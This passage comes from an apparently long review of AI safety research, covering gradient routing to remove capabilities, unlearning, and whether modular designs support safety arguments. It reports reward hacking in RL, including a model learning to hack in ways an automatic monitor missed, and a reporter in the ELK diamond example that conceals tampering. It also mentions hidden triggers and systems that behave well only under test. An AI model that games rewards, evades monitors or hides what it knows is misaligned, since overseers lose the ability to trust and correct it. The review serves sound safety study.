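In the first experiment, the team trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove their ability to predict Spanish. They hid some of the Spanish labels to imitate a poor classifier. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the team deleted the part of the network designated for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabeled text had less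 than 1% of its usual effect. It would have had its full effect if the team had only filtered out the labeled Spanish. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, the effect stayed between 0.5% and 2% of the usual level.

This share was lower in larger models. The team also varied both kinds of labeling error and found that masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless every Spanish story was labeled as Spanish. But masking also slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

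To look for absorption directly, the researchers switched off the masks and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's parameters. Spanish text would change the designated part much more than English text. The rest of the network had learned little Spanish, but both languages would change it by similar amounts. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

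In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The target was biology, about 4% of the text, and the labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter that deleted biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses comparable, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A large reduction is desirable for biology, the target, and undesirable for the other subjects.

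| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the computation saved on biology went to training on other articles. Masking removed the most biology, with a modest loss of general knowledge (the paper gives both 5% and 6%). But it reduced knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment much more than the weak filter did. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because biology helps with medicine, and some may have happened because the removed part of the network also absorbed knowledge that the model should have kept. The team argues for masking because it removes more biology than either filter for any given level of ability in these related subjects.

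The designated part was also poor at biology. Before its removal, the complete model did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. The method had kept biology out of the rest partly by preventing the model from learning much biology at all. A larger designated part and looser masking raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the figure after removal from 1% to 12%. A developer who wants a strong biology model for vetted users therefore has to accept less complete removal for everyone else.

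### Larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. These subjects made up 1% of the training text. Training on a text about one of them always updated that subject's module, and updated the shared parameters about half the time. The team measured a model's ability as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means it is as good as the ordinary model.

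Removing modules gave results close to those of filtering at every model size, though the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. With half the labels missing, a 400-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for the filtered model. It scored 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for the filtered model.

Roland's team found the same trade-off as Shilov's. They trained a small model on stories and varied how often texts on special topics could change the shared parameters. When these texts never changed the shared parameters, the model scored 0.88 on topics it was supposed to keep and 0.69 on topics it was supposed to lose. When they always did, it scored 1.04 on the topics to keep and 0.89 on the topics to lose.

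A simpler method worked about as well as routing when every text had a label. The team trained a shared model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a separate adapter for each subject, much as FlexOlmo adds experts. Routing did better when labels were missing or several subjects were active at once. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary. It has not used the method in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

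Routing can also target behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. An automatic monitor detected only some kinds of hacking. Attempts the monitor flagged changed only a removable adapter, and all others changed both that adapter and a permanent one. When the team took the removable adapter out of an 8-billion-parameter model, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. When they penalized the flagged attempts instead, the model learned to hack in ways the monitor missed.

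Absorption may not explain this success. A model that already earns rewards through detectable hacks has little to gain from other hacks, so it may rarely try them. Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory experiments they did not find the clear separation in the size of changes that Shilov's team had reported. Roland's team has not tested the explanation directly either. The evidence that routing has an advantage with incomplete labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for what causes it.

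### Is the capability absent from the rest of the network?

In these experiments, deleting the designated part clearly harmed the target capability. It usually spared general ability, at least after some repair, but often harmed performance on related subjects. Showing that the remaining parts lack the capability is harder, because a model that fails a test may still contain knowledge that no longer affects its answers to that test.

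In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used masks to store invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers, in known parameters of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then applied existing methods for making a trained model forget. The models' answers suggested that the methods had worked, but the methods had mostly missed the parameters that stored the details, and the details could resurface. When the researchers directed a simple method at those parameters, it removed the details much more durably.

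The same fact can also be stored more than once. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), language models rely on separate sets of parameters to use one fact in different tasks. Removing the set for one task lowered performance on that task by 29–89%, but lowered performance on other tasks using the same fact by at most 8%. A model that can no longer answer a direct question may therefore still use the fact in another kind of task.

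Cloud and colleagues tested more directly whether information was absent, using a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, then trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It rebuilt 5–9 but produced nearly the same blurry image for all of 0–4. This is strong evidence that the last 16 numbers lacked the information needed to rebuild 0–4, because a network trained on only half the digits normally encodes the other half well enough to rebuild them. But the test depends on having a decoder that would find the information if it were there, and nobody has a comparable decoder for everything a language model might know about virology.

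For language models, the best available standard is still a model that never saw the target text, as in the DEMix study. Researchers can also compare how quickly each model learns the capability when trained on it. Roland's team made this comparison with four story topics and included MaxEnt, a method that tries to make an ordinary model forget after training.

| Method | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief retraining |
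|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78, because much of what helps a model predict stories about aliens also appears in other stories. The models without their modules matched the filtered models on both measures, while MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge. Shilov's model also took about as long as filtered models to relearn biology fully. But at first it improved at biology faster than a weakly filtered model with similar general knowledge, so the team suspects that some of the removal was superficial.

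As with FlexOlmo's code expert, a model can match one that never saw the text and still have the capability. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 switchable neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, plus 500 neurons that every article used. When they switched off an article's combination, their 1-billion-parameter model lost most facts that it could have learned only from that article. It kept facts that appeared in other articles or could be inferred from them, as did a model retrained without the article. This is the right result for a copyright claim or a privacy request, but the same method could leave a dangerous capability in place.

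## Can a safety argument rest on what a module was designed to do?

A safety argument can rest on a module's design when the wiring alone makes the argument's premise true, for example the premise that a module has no way to send commands. The design isn't enough to support the premise that a module recognizes harm, because training determines what the module learns. Four well-known proposals for safer AI divide a system into parts with separate roles, and all four need both kinds of premise.

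### Structural and functional premises

An argument from architecture is a safety argument whose premise is that a module does what its designers intended. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system in which a planner proposes treatments and a second module estimates how likely each one is to cause serious harm. Engineers can check that the planner has no direct connection to the pharmacy by inspecting the code and the network. This is a structural premise, and it stays true whatever the planner learns. The claim that the second module's output is the probability of harm is a functional premise, which only measurement can establish.

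*Containment Verification* (2026) builds on the structural premise that every action of an AI agent has to pass through a boundary whose behavior the developers have proved mathematically. In the hospital, such a boundary could enforce a maximum dose even if the planner had learned something dangerous. The guarantee fails if the agent can affect the outside world by any other route, so the paper also recommends isolating the agent. The guarantee can't cover truthfulness or manipulation, because these depend on what the agent's words mean.

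Developers don't always use structural limits, even where they would be easy to add. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that benchmarks for AI agents often rely on the model, or on another neural network, to follow basic rules. One such rule is that an agent can't cancel a flight that has already taken place, which the booking tool could enforce by rejecting the request.

A structural premise can also guarantee less than it seems to. A module that doesn't receive patients' names directly may still get them through another module's output (a form of leakage). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a module can influence the people who read its answers even if it can't send commands.

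### LeCun's world model, cost and actor

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for actions with a low cost. The other two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which prepares the other modules for the current task. LeCun (2024) listed safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" among the goals for such systems. In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) still describes an agent that searches for actions "subject to safety guardrails", and AMI Labs, the company LeCun co-founded, describes its technology in the same way.

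The agent's choice works roughly like this:

chosen actions = the actions with the lowest task cost(predicted outcome), among those with guardrail cost(predicted outcome) ≤ limit

If the search is fixed code, it can't bypass the guardrail, which is a structural advantage over a language model that has only learned to refuse. But the guardrail applies to the predicted outcome, so the real outcome is safe only if the world model predicts it correctly and the guardrail cost detects any harm in it, and both are functional premises.

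According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a neural network trained by gradient descent. The intrinsic cost is the fixed part of the cost module, so it can't drift during training, but its designers still have to choose the right one. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the architecture could lead to controllable and kind AI only if someone solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost.

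Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that each module should be able to pass gradients to the modules before it. This makes end-to-end training possible, which in turn allows the kind of drift that occurred in the optical-flow networks.

The search can also turn rare errors into frequent ones. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and the dangerous ones are the fastest. If the world model overlooks the danger in 2% of them, two dangerous plans pass the guardrail. The agent then picks one of those two because they are the fastest plans left, even though the world model caught 98% of the dangerous plans. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. The MuZero experiments add to the concern, because those learned models were least accurate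 on plans the agent rarely chose.

LeCun's 2022 position paper proposes ways to train the modules but doesn't measure whether a trained world model and cost module would stop harmful plans.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. The alternative is a collection of services, which the forum LessWrong defines as systems that deliver bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

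In a later essay, Drexler describes "agencies", in which AI models fill separate roles such as planning. Tasks have time and budget limits, and plans pass between roles in a form that people can read. The limits are structural because operators can enforce them from outside. The assumption that a written plan describes what the system will do is a functional premise, and the concept scores that carried hidden information show how it can fail.

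Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. A module that only writes budgets might therefore also be able to attack a computer network. Because the proposal doesn't assume that a narrow role produces a narrow module, evidence of failed specialization weakens it less than it first appears to. But safety then has to come from the limits and from people's ability to check the plans.

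### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, combining the AI with three other parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

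The proof can hold even if nobody understands the AI, so the argument doesn't need a premise about what the AI's own modules learned. But it does need the world model and the specification to match reality. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
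| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |

At levels 1 and 2, the proof depends on something a network has learned. The specification can also depend on what a network has learned. One specification level uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to recognize concepts, so a rule such as "never leave a patient in pain" would depend on whether a network's "pain" output means pain.

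Small errors in the world model compound. If the model is wrong with probability ε at each step, a proof about n steps guarantees real-world safety with probability only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that probability is about 37% over 1,000 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning world models with a measurable error. A safety argument could use that measurement in place of an unsupported premise about what the module does, though an error measured in one environment may not hold in another.

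The main attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British research agency ARIA set up in 2024 to show that powerful AI could operate behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has since shifted its focus to a broader set of mathematical tools and to cybersecurity. Software is an easier place to start because a proof about a program needs a model of a computer rather than of patients or an economy.

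### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. It has two learned parts. The world model generates theories that explain the data, and the inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each part has its own training target. The world model should give each theory T a probability that depends on how well it explains the data D and on how simple it is:

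P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) P(T)

Every extra bit in a theory's description halves P(T), so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to include a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely. The inference machine should average the answers of all the theories, weighted by these probabilities. If two theories are equally likely, and a treatment has a 20% risk of harm under one and none under the other, the answer should be 10%. Ordinary training might produce a network that relies on only one of the theories and answers 20% or 0%.

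As a guardrail, the system would list plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is too high.

Bengio and colleagues support the functional premise mainly by arguing that each target has a single correct solution, which training approaches as computing power grows. With limited computing power, a network can miss a good theory entirely, and nothing in its output reveals the omission. If only the missing theory predicts a certain harm, the guardrail won't block it. The researchers suggest including all known scientific theories among the candidates and using wider safety margins, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the system will find better theories.

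The latest version, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), centers on a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. An Explainer suggests intermediate statements for it to reason with, and ordinary code outside the Predictor makes any decisions. Several premises are structural: the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, it learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in training rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Developers can check much of this in the training code, but the paper also states the last premise in a stricter mathematical form, which it calls "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

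The paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, among all the Predictors that random starting values could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a thousand. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. According to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

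They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each mistake were made by 1% of Predictors, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But trained networks often make many mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors treated any gently worded message as harmless, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be close to 1%.

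The theorem also doesn't cover honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, and it assumes that many acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. The guardrail blocks any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, by more than a set limit. If the limit is 0.1 and each of 100 answers adds 0.05, every answer passes, but together they could raise the probability of harm from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen.

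*AI Safety* (2026) treats a Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

| Proposal | Structural premise | Functional premise | Support for the functional premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | The search considers only plans that pass the guardrail | The world model predicts real outcomes, and the cost recognizes harm | Proposed training methods |
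| Drexler's services | Tasks have fixed time and budget limits | Written plans describe what the system will do | Conceptual argument |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The AI acts only if the verifier approves | Learned world models and concepts match reality | Audits and explicit uncertainty |
| Scientist AI | Training uses fixed data, and the Predictor has no memory between questions | Harm estimates are close to the correct probabilities | Convergence with unlimited computing power, and a conditional theorem |

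### Eliciting latent knowledge

A functional premise is especially hard to test when people can't tell whether the module's answers are right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if the actions let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

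The predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations to predict the video correctly. The researchers therefore imagine attaching a module called a reporter, which reads these computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases they understand well enough to label. At least two kinds of reporter would fit all the labels: a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into words, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

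| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| Obvious theft | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| Theft hidden by tampering | "No" | "Yes" | No |

If the labels are all correct, the two have the same training loss, just as two modules in a row produce the same output whether they multiply by 2 and 3 or by 6 and 1. They give different answers only in the cases that matter most. If people make any mistakes in the labels, the human simulator has the lower loss because it makes the same mistakes.

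The Alignment Research Center, where the three researchers developed the problem, offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator ignores much of the predictor's information. The center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. The reporter picks at random among situations that would look the same to a person, so its answers vary more without becoming more honest.

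Scientist AI, a newer reply, uses training data that distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so developers can ask what is true instead of what a person would say. The Explainer's statements also have to help the Predictor explain the data, which penalizes explanations that only sound good. This should help, but it doesn't settle what the statements mean. For most subjects, the data show only what people wrote, so the "X is true" variable could represent what well-informed people believe. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data more compactly than alternatives like this, and say that this premise needs empirical testing. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved ELK, because a network might represent things that it can't express in statements. They argue that their theorem doesn't need a full solution, but it still needs R and C to be small.

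Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid human labels altogether, but nobody can check what they say about a model's plans.

A guard doesn't need a reporter if it is strict enough. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that a guard that never makes a dangerous mistake can accept an action only if it is acceptable in every situation that fits the guard's observations. If a real diamond and a fake look the same on camera, a guard with only a camera has to reject the plan. Better sensors would let it accept more plans. Taking more possible situations into account can only make it stricter.

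### A worked safety case

Before a system goes into use, engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often have to present evidence that it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses safety cases for advanced AI, emphasizes that developers should maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system.

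In the hospital example, the claim might be "The harm-estimating module will stop dangerous plans." The argument is that the module estimates the probability of serious harm, and fixed code blocks any plan with an estimate of 1% or more. The claim follows only if the developers can show five things:

| What they must show | Evidence from design | Evidence from measurement | What could still go wrong |
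|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are accurate | Training on the outcomes of past treatments | Share of dangerous plans missed, for each kind of harm | A good average hides one drug that the module always misjudges |
| The system uses the estimates | Fixed code compares each estimate with 1% | High estimates inserted by testers stop every plan | Staff learn to override the warnings |
| No plan can bypass the module | Only one route leads to the pharmacy | Testers try to order drugs in other ways | Two orders pass separately but are dangerous together |
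| Further training doesn't change the module | Frozen parameters | Repeated tests after every update | A new planner describes treatments differently |
| The module works on new inputs | Automatic refusal of unfamiliar drugs | Tests on new drugs and on plans designed to fool the module | The planner finds a weakness that the testers missed |

A harm estimator could have high overall accuracy by distinguishing very ill patients from healthy ones, even if it couldn't tell a safe treatment from a dangerous one for the same patient. Value networks for language models had a similar weakness. Testers should therefore test the estimator on several treatments for each patient.

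The size of the test also matters. If the module catches all of 3,000 dangerous plans chosen at random, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of such plans. If the planner proposed 10,000 dangerous plans a year, the module could still miss as many as ten. The calculation applies only to plans like those in the test. If the planner's training rewards it for getting plans approved, it may learn to produce the kind that the module misses, so the developers need to repeat the test with plans the planner produces after that training.

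Developers can more easily show that the system uses the harm estimates when the code that reads them is fixed. If the planner were instead a network that received the estimate as one input among many, end-to-end training could teach it to ignore the estimate. If the harm estimator were a group of experts inside a larger model, the developers would also need to show that the group does estimate harm. Only one of six expert families in Command A+ clearly passed a test of whether it did its job.

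*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail for computer programs can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, possibly many. A finite list of forbidden programs can't block every dangerous one, even if it also blocks safe ones. The result concerns programs in general, so a hospital can avoid this limit by having the planner fill in a simple order form instead of writing code.

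All five parts have to hold. Someone who is 95% confident in each may be only 75% confident in the whole argument, if the possible failures don't overlap.

### What can design add to testing?

Testing also has serious gaps, so dismissing evidence from design would be a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without knowing what it is. And a system that detects a test might behave well only during that test.

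Design can cover cases that nobody thought to test. For example, a maximum dose in the pharmacy's software applies to every order. Restricting a module's inputs can also rule out some shortcuts. If the harm estimator doesn't receive the prescribing doctor's name, directly or through other inputs, it can't learn to approve everything that a careful doctor prescribes. Localized training can give developers a reason to expect a capability in one part of a network, although they still have to test the other parts.

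A design with two harm estimators could be much safer than a design with one. If each misses one dangerous plan in 1,000 and their errors are independent, only one in a million gets past both. But two networks trained on the same records may well miss the same plans. If 10% of the plans that the first misses also get past the second, one in 10,000 gets past both. Independence is therefore another functional premise, which developers can test by counting how often both modules miss the same plan.

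Even when a premise is about what a module learned, the module's design can affect how much a test result should convince us. Suppose a test passes 95% of modules that learned their intended function and 20% of those that didn't. If 60% of modules with a similar design and training learn their intended function, a module that passes has an 88% chance of having learned it. If only 20% do, the chance is 54%.
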